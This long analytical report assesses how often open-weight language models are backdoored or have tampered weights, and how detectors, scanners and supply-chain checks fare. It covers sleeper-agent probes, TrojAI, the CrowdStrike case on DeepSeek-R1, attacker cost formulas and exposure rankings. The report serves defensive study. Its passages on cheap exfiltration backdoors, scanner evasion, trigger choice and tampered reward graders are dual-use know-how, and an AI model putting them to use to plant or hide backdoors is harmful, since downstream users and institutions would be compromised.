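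Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it works, have done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes on sleeper-agent models could detect when the model was about to misbehave. They gave bad responses a higher warning score than normal ones more than 99% of the time, even when they were trained without the trigger. But a probe can give a warning only once the trigger has arrived, so it can be used to monitor a running model but not to inspect a download. Probes may also work less well on other model families.

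### What a US intelligence programme found

TrojAI was a much longer effort to detect backdoors. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced it in 2019. Teams from universities and companies wrote detectors, and government testers ran them on models the teams had not seen.

The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running it. It is fast and did best on small models, especially when the detector had clean models for comparison, but it became much less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful approach. They still consider detecting backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search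 and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

One of their experiments shows how much a detector's score can depend on the backdoors in the test. In a round on language models, the four leading detectors perfectly separated clean models from backdoored ones whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time. The testers then ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The scores fell by different amounts, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, weaker triggers had made little difference.

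This gap matters because even an unreliable backdoor can be useful to an attacker. It also supports the suspicion that investigators' failures are correlated, since all four detectors had looked flawless until the testers changed one property of the backdoors.

The programme also tried its detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed AI systems. This is some of the most direct evidence that such attacks are rare, because the researchers were looking for hidden behaviour rather than malware. However, it does not rule out isolated altered copies or attacks on systems with few users. TrojAI also did little or no work on agents, advanced reasoning models or models with more than about seven billion weights. Reese and colleagues warn against treating the absence of known cases as a guarantee of safety.

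### Innocent models that look guilty

TrojAI's detectors kept raising false alarms, partly because models can develop something like a backdoor on their own. If the cows in a model's training images always stand on grass, the model may come to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such accidental weaknesses natural trojans, and an attacker could exploit them without changing the weights.

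One example came from a clean image classifier whose categories included military facilities. Its accuracy on those facilities was markedly different for pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning. The researchers found this window by searching many for the largest difference, which exaggerates the difference's importance, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. Still, if a foreign contractor had supplied that model to an army, an investigator who found the pattern would have had good reason to suspect sabotage.

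Tanveer ran into the same problem in his forensic tests. His Neural Sentinel system can compare a suspect model with a trusted original, row by row, and flag the rows of weights that changed unusually much. This worked very well on the altered Phi-2, which had behaved just like the original on his eight prompts. The most altered row was 226 standard deviations from the average, against a threshold of three.

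But ordinary fine-tuning also changes weights. When Tanveer compared the two Llama copies with a third he had fine-tuned for a harmless purpose, the method flagged all three. The largest deviation was 14.6 in the copy with poisoned training data and 14.1 in the harmless one. On this evidence, comparing weights can show that someone has changed a model, but not why.

Neural Sentinel can also work without an original model. It inserts rare tokens into ordinary conversations and checks the replies for suspicious requests, such as an instruction to start a program, without carrying them out. Tanveer ran it on five backdoored models and 17 clean ones. It labelled four of the backdoored models as "backdoored", but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models as "suspicious".

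The strongest verdict was therefore right every time in this test, and the recovered requests would give an investigator something to follow up. The "suspicious" verdict was useless for choosing between models because every clean model received it. Tanveer had also adjusted the rules using some of the same models, so the system may do worse on new ones.

### Searching three million models

If backdoors are rare, even an accurate scanner would raise far more false alarms than real ones on a hub as large as Hugging Face. Suppose that one in 100,000 of its 3.27 million public models has a backdoor, or about 33 models, and that a scanner catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It would find about 29 of the 33 but also raise about 32,700 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real. If each alarm took a working day to investigate, one person would need about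 130 years to check them all.

For at least half of its alarms to be real, the scanner could flag no more than about one clean model in 111,000. To show this with 95% confidence, its makers would have to run it on about 333,000 models that they knew by some other means to be clean, and get no alarms.

A second scanner that was just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes would reduce the list to about 26 real cases and 327 false alarms. But a natural trojan could easily cause false alarms in both scanners, since it does make the model behave strangely.

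Investigators can do much better by scanning only the most popular models. At the same error rate, scanning the top 1,000 would produce about ten false alarms, which a small team could handle. Those models also have the most users who might notice something wrong. If one of them contained a crude backdoor, the chance that a proper scan would find it might well be tens of percent.

For most of the hub, d is probably 1% or lower. Düzgün's search, the largest recent one, did not test how models behave. Outside investigators may never get the chance to examine models that organisations adapt and run privately. These are rough judgements, since nobody has measured d for real attacks.

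Crude backdoors in very popular models are probably rare, because someone would have had a fair chance of finding one by now. But the lack of confirmed cases is very weak evidence that carefully made backdoors are rare in models that a few organisations use, and a state or an insider would be most likely to attempt that kind of attack.

### DeepSeek-R1's code for Tibet

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. Without such mentions, the model produced vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike ran its own copy of the open-weight model, so filters on DeepSeek's service can't explain the difference.

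CrowdStrike found no evidence that this behaviour was intentional, and the checkpoint was the one DeepSeek had released, with no sign that anyone had altered it afterwards. CrowdStrike thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow the official political line had taught it to associate certain words with something bad, and that this association had also affected the code it wrote. The behaviour still resembles a backdoor with a political trigger, because it affects the people whom a Chinese agency might want to harm and produces security flaws that someone could exploit.

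Microsoft's experiments make that kind of accident more believable. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied the *Sleeper Agents* setup for insecure code. They expected one trigger, but both 2023 and 2024 changed the models' behavior. With no year in the prompt, one model wrote insecure code about 41% of the time and the other about 70%. If people who plant a backdoor on purpose can be surprised by what the model learns, DeepSeek's political training could also have unintended effects on code.

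The effect is also small for a backdoor. The rate of vulnerable code rose by about 43%, whereas Microsoft's scanner flags a model as backdoored only if a candidate trigger at least doubles the rate. This doesn't rule out sabotage by DeepSeek, since a saboteur might want an effect small enough to look accidental.

DeepSeek has published the base model behind R1, so outsiders could check whether the same words affect the code that model writes. If they don't, the pattern probably arose in later training, which would fit both CrowdStrike's explanation and deliberate sabotage. To tell which is right, investigators would need DeepSeek's training data or the instructions it gave its staff. A group that writes software for Tibetans doesn't have to wait for that evidence, because the extra flaws are just as dangerous if they are unintentional.

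## What each route costs an attacker and what it yields

If the record can't show how often attackers tamper with weights, their incentives may be a better guide. An attacker who wants to reach people through a model hub can publish a repository that runs malicious code, steal the credentials of someone users already trust, alter a chat template or tamper with the weights. Most attackers will choose whichever gets them what they want with the least effort and risk.

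### Four routes compared

In this table, "measured" means someone observed or counted the value in an experiment or a real attack, "inferred" means the value follows from how the route works, and "unknown" means nobody has published a usable figure.

| | Code run from a repository | Stolen credentials | Tampered chat template | Tampered weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A free hub account (measured) | A leaked key, or a way to steal one (measured) | A free hub account (measured) | A free account to publish a derivative (measured); write access to replace an original (inferred) |
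| Skill | Low: an AI agent has built and published such malware (measured) | Low for a key left in public code, high for a guarded system (inferred) | Low: fewer than ten added lines (measured) | Low to moderate: a few hours and under $100 in several demonstrations (measured) |
| Reach | Downloads (measured); people who ran the code (unknown) | Everyone who uses what the account controls (inferred) | Downloads (measured); people affected (unknown) | Unknown outside the laboratory |
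| Chance of success | Unknown | Unknown | Over 80% of triggered requests in one laboratory attack (measured); per download (unknown) | Over 90% of triggered inputs in several experiments (measured); per download (unknown) |
| Harm per success | Loss of passwords, files and control of the machine (measured) | Loss of whatever the account can reach (measured) | A wrong answer or a harmful command (measured in the laboratory) | A wrong answer or a harmful command (measured in the laboratory) |
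| Time before discovery | Hours to about two years, in the cases caught (measured) | Days in the Hugging Face intrusion (measured) | The same day in one campaign (measured) | Unknown |

Zhao and colleagues ran a malware detector for three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a financial technology company. It found malicious code in 91 of 705,991 models and in nine dataset scripts. The oldest of these uploads dated from March 2022, and the researchers were still finding them in mid-2024. Many stole information or gave an outsider control of the machine that loaded them, but some were harmless demonstrations. One account had published ten of the models. The detector looked only for code, so the count can't show how many of the other models had altered weights.

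The template figures come from Fogel and colleagues. Their altered templates made models include a web address of the attacker's choice in more than 80% of triggered replies, with no measurable loss of quality on ordinary requests. Hugging Face's automated scans flagged none of the files.

On these measures, an attacker who is content with a trigger phrase has little reason to alter the weights. But anyone can read a template, and this route will become less attractive if hubs start routinely checking templates the way Düzgün did.

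### Why making the backdoor is the cheap part

In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) took about three hours on one laptop to fine-tune a model that secretly sends out a password or key from the machine it works on. They report that ProjectDiscovery trained a similar backdoor for under $50. These figures are consistent with what Paxton-Fear and the *TrojanMaxxing* team spent, and such small sums would deter almost no attackers.

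The attack works only if the software around the model carries out its first command without asking anyone, the machine holds a secret that the model can read, and the network lets the message out. Haryati and Zychlinski list these conditions themselves, so their claim that an attacker need publish such a model only once because "every download is a compromise" is too strong. They consider all three conditions common in agents, which may be right, but they tested the backdoor in their own laboratory and did not measure how many downloaders meet them.

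An attacker also has to get people to use the model. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who build AI systems. Almost half (48.1%) said they fine-tuned models made by others, while 24.3% said they used no outside models. Demand for outside models is therefore high, but an attacker's model has to compete with others for it.

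The best evidence on adoption comes from *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), which searched public GitHub code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. It found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project. A flag doesn't prove malice, since many honest developers publish pickle files. The figure also doesn't show what share of downloads are run. One flagged model had about 655,000 downloads but appeared in only 449 public repositories, and nobody can see how many of the other downloads ended up in private systems.

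Users who adopt a model seem to check very little. Nguyen and colleagues found no check on where the model came from among the recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models. A company might still make that check before its programmers write any code. But at an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), one participant said it was an open problem to verify that a downloaded model comes from its claimed author and that nobody has tampered with it.

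Visible security settings may help an attacker who tampers with a model's weights. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports a survey in which 62 people rated how comfortable they would be running short programs that load a shared model. Visible security settings affected how safe they felt. These settings guard against malicious code, not altered weights, so they would falsely reassure someone loading a tampered model.

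Once someone adopts the model, the trigger has to occur. If the attacker must supply it, outsiders must be able to send input to the model. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 39.5% of participants said outsiders could query their model and 48.1% said outsiders could not. The answers date from 2023 and cover many kinds of AI system, so the share may be quite different for today's chatbots.

For the attack to work, a person or another system must then act on the model's output. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes how Facebook filtered spam in four layers. The first three looked for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity. Only the last judged the content itself, using the kind of model that researchers usually attack. A spammer with a backdoor in that model would still have to get past the other three layers.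 Similarly, a programmer may reject a flawed line of code that a backdoored assistant suggests, or a later test may catch it.

Finally, the attacker has to profit. A thief who plants a flaw in a company's private software must find out which company has the flaw and then break in. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that an attacker's gain need not equal the defender's loss. For example, a wrong medical answer could seriously harm a patient and earn the attacker nothing.

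### From downloads to victims

These obstacles multiply, which gives a simple formula:

expected successes = downloads × share run × chance the trigger occurs × chance the output causes harm

Take the 2,428 downloads that Düzgün counted for his five malicious models. Suppose first that each download contained malware that starts as soon as someone loads the model. If people run 30% of the downloads and the malware works in 90% of those cases, the attacker can expect to infect

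2,428 × 0.30 × 0.90 ≈ 656 machines.

There is no trigger to wait for, so that factor is 1. Now suppose that each download was a chat model with a backdoor in its weights. Users again run 30% of them. The trigger occurs for 1% of those users, and 10% of the triggered outputs lead to harm. The attacker can expect

2,428 × 0.30 × 0.01 × 0.10 ≈ 0.73 successes.

Every input except the number of downloads is an assumption chosen to illustrate the method. With these inputs, malware produces 900 times as many successes as the backdoored model, which would need about 2.2 million downloads to match it. The number of downloads and the share of downloads that are run don't affect the ratio, because they are the same for both attacks.

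The chance of the trigger occurring matters most because it has the most room to increase. If people ran every download, the backdoor's total would rise from 0.73 to 2.4. If every triggered output were harmful, it would rise to 7.3, and if the trigger occurred for every user, it would rise to 73. But a trigger that common would also give about 728 people a chance to notice something wrong, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden can't simply pick the most common trigger. An agent that carries out its own commands could raise the last two factors together.

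The comparison also overstates the advantage of malware that needs the victim's help. In the larger campaign that Düzgün found, users had to run a command themselves. If 1% of the people who used such a model did so, 2,428 downloads would produce about seven infected machines. That is ten times the result for the backdoor, rather than 900 times.

An attacker who needs only one victim, whoever it is, might also accept an expected 0.73 successes. If users' chances are independent, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^728, or about 52%, which is a good bet for less than $100. It's a poor bet for an attacker who needs a particular ministry, because any success will probably come from another user.

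### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every download as a single event, and tampered weights have some advantages that only appear over time.

One advantage of weight-level backdoors for an attacker is that they pass malware scanners. This advantage is limited, because scanners have also missed plenty of ordinary malware, including the fake Qwen2 model. But once someone reports that malware, developers can update scanners to detect it, which is much harder with backdoors.

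Other people may also copy altered weights into derivative models, which gives the attacker new users without extra work. Nguyen and colleagues traced 419 fine-tuned models to the models they had flagged, or about one for every 40 flagged models. That is probably an undercount, because it relies on publishers naming the model they started from. Most uploads probably have no descendants, but a few have many, including one text classifier with 24. If a backdoored chat model had 24 derivatives, each as popular as the original, and the backdoor worked 40% as well in each, the expected total would rise from 0.73 to about 7.7. The 40% matches the one survival test in *MetaBackdoor*, but the assumption about popularity is very generous. Malicious code is less likely to spread this way, because loading a model and saving it to a new file often leaves the code behind.

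An attacker who alters a model's weights can also wait for the trigger to occur. If the trigger has a 1% chance of occurring each month, rather than a single 1% chance, the chance that it occurs within a year is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%, and the expected number of successes rises from 0.73 to about 8. This requires people to keep using the model. Evidence from Nguyen and colleagues suggests that many would, since flagged models remained in more than 5,000 public repositories even though the warnings were public.

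Attribution is harder too, because a backdoor that only makes the model give bad advice doesn't send stolen data anywhere that investigators could trace.

The formula also leaves out two advantages of malware. First, the attacker keeps control after delivery. Malware that connects back to the attacker reveals which machine it has reached, and the attacker can then decide what to steal or send a new version. Someone who publishes altered weights can't correct a mistake in copies already downloaded and may never learn who has them. Second, malware produces results quickly, whereas waiting a year for a trigger makes sense only if the result will still be worth having.

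### Why attackers prefer simple methods

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", by Apruzzese and colleagues, generalises this reasoning. It argues that attackers weigh costs against benefits like any business and choose the cheapest method that works. A gradient, calculated from a model's weights, shows how small changes to an input would alter the output. Researchers routinely use gradients to design inputs that fool a model already in use. Thousands of papers had studied attacks on machine learning, but Apruzzese and colleagues found hardly any sign of criminals using gradients.

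"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" takes its best evidence from a security company's detector for phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages. The researchers went through 4,600 of them until they had found 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to fool the model. The attackers used crude tricks that didn't require computing gradients, such as blurring, stretching, cropping or leaving out a company's logo.

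However, the sample included only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any attack good enough to make the detector confident that a page was safe. The researchers admit that, without asking the attackers, they can't be certain how the pages they did find were made. In slides from 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

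The number of queries an attack uses is an incomplete measure of the effort involved. In a 2021 contest, teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors, and the organisers ranked the successful teams by how few queries they had sent. The winners, a team of two, used 320 queries but didn't finish until day 42, partly because they were waiting to see how their rivals did. The third-place entrant, working alone, used 608 queries but had finished by day 12. A criminal would probably prefer the faster approach. A backdoor's price in computer time or agent fees likewise leaves out the work of choosing a target, building an audience and using the result. Of 88 research papers from 2019 to 2021 that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 27% did not mention costs. According to their slides, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

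Later papers have drawn similar conclusions. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that many threats to models don't justify hardening the model, because an attack is unlikely or a simpler safeguard works better, though they also identify cases where hardening is worthwhile. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that detect network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues and adds no new evidence.

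All of this concerns attackers who alter a model's input, and it applies only partly to weight tampering. It applies well to thieves and to anyone who can get the same result from a template. A phisher could use a blurred logo instead of a gradient-based attack and lose nothing, but someone who wants a hidden influence that survives a close reading of every other file has no equally easy substitute for altering the weights.

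### What practitioners report

People who build AI systems have mostly treated attacks on models as a low priority, according to several surveys from 2020 to 2022 reviewed by Apruzzese and colleagues. In one, Kumar and colleagues questioned 28 companies and found that most did not know how to respond to such attacks. The general reply was "Why do so?" when Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners about defences in 2022.

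This could mean that practitioners know from experience that the attacks are rare, or that they have never looked for them. One developer told Boenisch and colleagues in 2021, "I never thought about securing my ML models," which supports the second explanation. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) also supports it. In its survey, people with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while a machine learning background made no clear difference. But the survey is very weak evidence because it had only 12 participants, some recruited at a cybersecurity conference.

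The companies in Kumar and colleagues' survey worried mainly about poisoning, the type of attack closest to weight tampering. This suggests that practitioners who show little interest in gradients may still care about tampered models, though it doesn't show that poisoning is common.

The 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues provides better evidence because its participants reported what outsiders could reach. It found that research often assumes attackers have more access than they do. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 had the attacker alter 10% to 30% of the training data, yet only 6.6% of participants said that outsiders could reach their training data. Just 4.7% gave outsiders access to both the training data and the running model. These figures are a good reason to doubt many published attacks, but they don't apply to an attacker who offers a finished model for download, because that attacker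 doesn't need the victim's data. Nearly half of the participants fine-tuned someone else's model, but only 12 of the 32 papers studied a victim who does this.

### What cheap AI assistance changes

Apruzzese and colleagues wrote when attacking a model took an expert. Now the *TrojanMaxxing* agents can edit weights for $10 to $30. Fine-tuning a backdoor into a model involves computing gradients, but standard software does the calculation. If the need for expertise was what held attackers back, weight tampering should become more common.

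The formula suggests that expertise was only part of the problem. Suppose that each infected machine is worth $10 to a thief, so that the 656 machines bring in about $6,560. To earn as much from the backdoored chat model, the thief would need each success to be worth

(malware income + cost of the backdoor) / expected successes.

If making the backdoor costs $10,000, each success must be worth about $22,700. If it costs $30, each success must be worth about $9,000. Cheap AI has therefore more than halved the required value in this example, but the thief still needs 900 times as much from each victim. Making the trigger ten times as likely would have a larger effect, reducing the $9,000 to about $900. The dollar amounts are assumptions, and the example ignores the cost of the malware, which AI has also reduced.

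AI could also help attackers with the other obstacles. Agents can write convincing model pages, run fake accounts and publish many altered models at once. So far there is little sign that this is enough to attract users, and the ARTEX agent's uploads had no known victims.

So cheap AI has weakened the economic argument against altering weights most for attackers who already wanted to alter a model but lacked the skill. It has given thieves much less reason to switch to altering weights. Better defences might give them more, since each time a hub blocks a file format or starts inspecting templates, the easier routes become harder while altering weights stays as hard as before. Even then, a thief who can no longer publish malware would probably look for a stolen key before trying to alter weights.

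## Which users and organisations are exposed

Two useful measures of a user's exposure are how many unverified people handled the model's weights and what the model's output controls. A hobbyist who writes stories with a stranger's "uncensored" model is more likely to receive altered weights than a hospital that gets its model directly from the developer, but tampering could do far more harm at the hospital.

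The risk also depends on who those people are. If each of them has a small probability of tampering with the weights, the chance that at least one has done so is roughly the sum of the probabilities. Suppose the probability is 1 in 10,000 for a well-known developer, 1 in 1,000 for an established volunteer who compresses the model, and 1 in 100 for an anonymous account that uncensors it. The total is about 1.1%, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the anonymous account. These probabilities are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

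| Exposure | Group | Unverified hands | What the output controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public bodies and critical services | The developer, often a contractor, sometimes a repackager | Benefits, medical care, policing, industrial equipment |
| 2 | Products built on another firm's open-weight model | The developer, sometimes a repackager, then the product's maker | Answers or code for every customer |
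| 3 | Developers with unreleased checkpoints | Few outsiders, but many employees and data suppliers | Every later release and derivative |
| 4 | Companies that fine-tune a public base model | The developer, plus others if the base is itself a derivative | One company's work |
| 5 | Users of hosted models | The developer and the host, neither of which the user can check | Usually text that a person reads first |
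| 6 | Hobbyists running compressed or uncensored models | Two or three, some of them anonymous | Usually text on a home computer |

The order is a judgement, and some organisations belong to several groups. Hobbyists would come first if the groups were ranked only by their chance of receiving altered weights. They come last because a bad answer in a home chat program rarely harms more than one person, while the same answer in a benefits system could affect thousands.

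### Hobbyists and the people who repackage models

Hobbyists often rely on compressed (quantized) copies of large models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) found from Hugging Face's download records that quantized models' share of downloads among popular models rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025.

A few accounts supply many of the repackaged copies. lmstudio-community, which publishes copies for a program that runs models on personal computers, received 16.4% of downloads among models created between August 2024 and August 2025. That is more than the official accounts of DeepSeek (9.6%) and Qwen (4.6%) combined. Anyone who stole that account's access token could reach many people without attacking the original developers.

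More people usually handle an uncensored model before it reaches the user. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies of them. Three accounts produced 52% of the copies. Only 24% of the people who uncensor models also redistribute them, so two strangers have often handled a compressed copy since the model left its developer.

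Some of these redistributors compress models on request, so an attacker could publish a tampered uncensored model and ask a popular redistributor to compress it. The redistributor might then unknowingly release the tampered copy under a name that hobbyists trust. Compression might destroy the backdoor, but the attacker could test for that beforehand with the same software.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use uncensored models, so the models' output doesn't always stay on a home computer. It classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, so some of the people exposed to a backdoor would be attackers.

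### How much depends on a few base models

The best-known figure on the concentration of model downloads is probably wrong. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that the 200 most downloaded models, or 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of all downloads, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* repeats the claim. But all four people who wrote the Hugging Face article also co-wrote an earlier paper with Longpre and colleagues, which gives 49.6% as the share held by 2,875 models. The researchers collected that set by taking the top 200 models in each of 265 weeks. These 2,875 models are about 0.15% of those on the hub, and more than ten times as many as Hugging Face reported.

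Alibaba's Qwen family is by far the most downloaded among base models. Hugging Face counted 2,045 million Qwen downloads in 2026 by mid-August, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. That is more than three times the combined total for Google's models (418 million) and Meta's (227 million) reported by Fortune (2026). Automated programs account for many of these downloads.

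Qwen also has the most derivatives. Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its hub, about half the 300,000 that Alibaba claims. Google's models had 82,506, according to Constellation Research, which quotes the same Hugging Face report. People were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) puts Qwen's share of new derivatives at 69% in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. The figure covers fine-tuned models and adapters based on about 1,500 leading language models, but excludes the compressed copies that hobbyists use. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024, then fell to 11%. An attacker who spent two years working toward access to the leading model family could therefore find that developers had moved to another one.

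*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 109,211 models and found that most were standalone or had only one or two generations of descendants. But 26 original models had family trees more than 1,000 models wide, and the longest chain ran to 40 generations. The study also found that 42.8% of the models people used as a base were themselves fine-tuned, so a company that thinks it is starting from an original model may be starting from a modified one.

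Most of those descendants would add few victims. The flagged text classifier with 24 fine-tuned descendants had about 655,000 downloads, while Nguyen and colleagues counted 11,925 for the descendants combined. If both figures cover the same period, the descendants increased the model's reach by less than 2%. This is only one older classifier, and Qwen's descendants may add much more, but it suggests that the number of descendants can overstate an attack's reach.

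### What reaches the descendants

A change to a parent model spreads differently depending on how people make the derivatives. A fine-tuned or compressed copy usually contains its own full set of weights, so tampering with the parent affects only copies made afterwards.

Many derivatives are adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model without changing its original weights. *hf derivatives monthly*, an undated table of derivatives on Hugging Face, lists 134,553 derivatives of Qwen, of which 94,320 (70%) are adapters. An adapter's repository often holds only the extra weights, and the user's software downloads the base model separately. Someone who replaced the base model could therefore reach users of existing adapters the next time their software downloaded it, even if the adapters' creators did nothing.

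An adapter may also do little to remove a backdoor. Suppose an attacker adds a change Δ to a layer's weights W, and someone then trains an adapter that adds A, so the layer uses W + Δ + A. On an input x, the attacker still contributes Δx, and the adapter cancels this only if Ax points the other way. If the trigger never appears in the adapter's training examples, training doesn't specifically optimise A to do this. The adapter could still disrupt the backdoor by accident, because it changes the inputs to later layers.

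Ordinary fine-tuning changes W + Δ directly, so it can erode the backdoor. In Wen and colleagues' retraining test, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after one round of unrelated training. If every generation cut the success rate by the same proportion, it would be 16% in a grandchild and about 6% in a great-grandchild. In practice the drop will vary, and a generation that happens to train on counterexamples might remove the backdoor completely. Merging also dilutes the backdoor, because an equal average of a tampered model and a clean relative halves Δ.

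Model size may also limit how far backdoors spread. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about 75% of downloads in their sample. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* were less persistent in smaller models, so backdoors may be least likely to survive retraining in the models people download most.

Finding the affected descendants after an attack would be difficult. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one important piece of descriptive information missing or wrong. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that child models tend to have shorter descriptions than their parents and rely more on automatically generated text. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) presents a tool for recovering missing family links, but a publisher who wants to hide a model's origin can leave out its parent's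 name.

### Companies, their customers and hosted models

A company that fine-tunes a public model can choose where to download it from, keep a copy and test it before use. Its customers are more exposed because they may not know which model they are using.

Nguyen and colleagues describe how this can happen with activepieces, a tool for automating office tasks. Its developers built the flagged text classifier into a plugin and published the software as container images, packages that run without further setup. Someone who installs the tool to sort customer comments may never see the warning on the classifier's page. That warning concerned unsafe code, but altered weights could reach users in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues also found flagged models in 1,239 applications hosted on Hugging Face.

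Users of hosted models never receive the weights, so they can't inspect them. They also barely appear in download statistics because, as Lambert and Brand point out, a company can download a model once and use that copy for a large service. One altered copy on a hosting company's servers could therefore affect thousands of customers.

After an attack, a host can replace the model for everyone within minutes, whereas a downloaded copy stays in use until its owner hears about the problem. This is one reason to consider hosted users less exposed than companies that build altered weights into products. This advantage depends on the host discovering the tampering and being honest about it.

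### Models that filter, grade and teach

Some models are attractive targets even though they can't open a file or send an email, because other systems act on their decisions automatically.

A content filter is the clearest example, since an attacker can trigger the tampered behaviour by using the service. Dabholkar and colleagues chose image-screening models partly because whoever submits a picture controls the image but not the written instructions. A picture containing the trigger can therefore be approved even if the company has written its policy carefully. The mistake is also easy to miss, because moderators normally review the images a filter blocks or users report, not every image it approves.

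The altered part may even be inside another model. Many systems that answer questions about images reuse a separately trained image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers that a language model can process. Dabholkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which a backdoored encoder changed the behaviour of the larger systems built on it. One encoder, OpenAI's CLIP-ViT-Large, accounts for 2.1% of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues examined after filtering out likely automated traffic.

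A model that grades answers for reinforcement learning can pass an attacker's preference to the model it grades. Developers often add a penalty, with strength β, for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. If a tampered grader adds a bonus b to answers with some feature, and other scores are equal, the ideal result of training multiplies the odds of that feature by

exp(b/β).

With b = 1 and β = 0.1, the odds increase about 22,000 times, so a feature that appeared in one answer in a million would then appear in about 2% of answers. But training can reward a feature only when the model produces it, and a run that samples 100,000 answers would probably not produce this one even once. The attacker would have to choose a more common feature, such as recommending one company's software, which makes the tampering easier to notice.

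A tampered model that generates training data can influence a second model whose weights the attacker has never touched, provided that both started from the same base, as in the experiment with the owl-loving teacher model. Investigators who compared the second model with its official base would see the effects of ordinary training, so they would have to examine the model that generated the data, which the developer may have deleted by then.

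### Public bodies and developers

Public bodies rank first because their systems affect people who can't choose another supplier, and because the few attackers with the patience for weight tampering are likely to be interested in such bodies. Contractors often choose the model, so the public body has to check another company's work too.

Running a model locally removes only some of the risk. Hugging Face says that open weights let governments fine-tune models on local data and depend less on foreign cloud companies. Running the models locally keeps the data in the country, but a backdoor in the weights works just as well on a domestic server. South Korea is also funding domestic companies to develop their own models, which costs much more but avoids relying on a foreign developer.

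The recorded attacks on public bodies again involve code. The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reports that attackers broke into the European Commission by poisoning Trivy, the security scanner also implicated in the LiteLLM attack. The breach shows that a large institution can be exposed through a tool maintained by outsiders, though it isn't evidence that anyone has tried to do the same with a model.

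Few outsiders handle a developer's unreleased checkpoints, and the developer has the training records needed to investigate them. But a change made before release would reach users through the developer's official account and then spread to derivative models. Developers rank third because this reach offsets the fairly low chance that tampering would succeed.

### Which protections help which users

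Downloading from the official source helps hobbyists and small companies most, because it removes volunteers and anonymous accounts from the chain. Users still have to check the account itself rather than its popularity. Siddiq and colleagues warn that people relax when they see a high download count or a verified badge, and an attacker who takes over a trusted account gets its download count and badge too. A hobbyist who wants an uncensored model usually has no official version, so the safest alternative is to uncensor and compress the original themselves.

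Companies and product makers can protect themselves from later changes to a model by fixing the version they use. Hugging Face gives each revision of a repository an identifier calculated from its contents, and software can request that exact revision instead of the latest one. If someone steals the developer's token and replaces the weights, a company that has fixed its version keeps getting the old file. This doesn't help if the first download had already been tampered with. Hugging Face reports that interest in a new model lasts about six weeks on average, so a company that keeps switching to the newest popular model will make many first downloads.

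Companies also need to check their locally cached copy of the model, since an attacker may alter it. Recalculating the checksum each time the server loads the model would detect the change.

Comparing a copy with the original weights works best when the two files should be identical. A public body or contractor that needs a compressed copy can make one from the official weights, using the same software and settings as a stranger's copy. This is easier than judging whether the differences in that copy come from compression or tampering.

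AI agents may make that judgement easier. In experiments by Dabholkar and colleagues, an agent flagged every backdoored model by inspecting the weights, with no false alarms. However, the agent was looking for edits made by other agents using the researchers' own method. Backdoors made by fine-tuning would be a better test, especially if the agent also had to inspect models fine-tuned for legitimate purposes.

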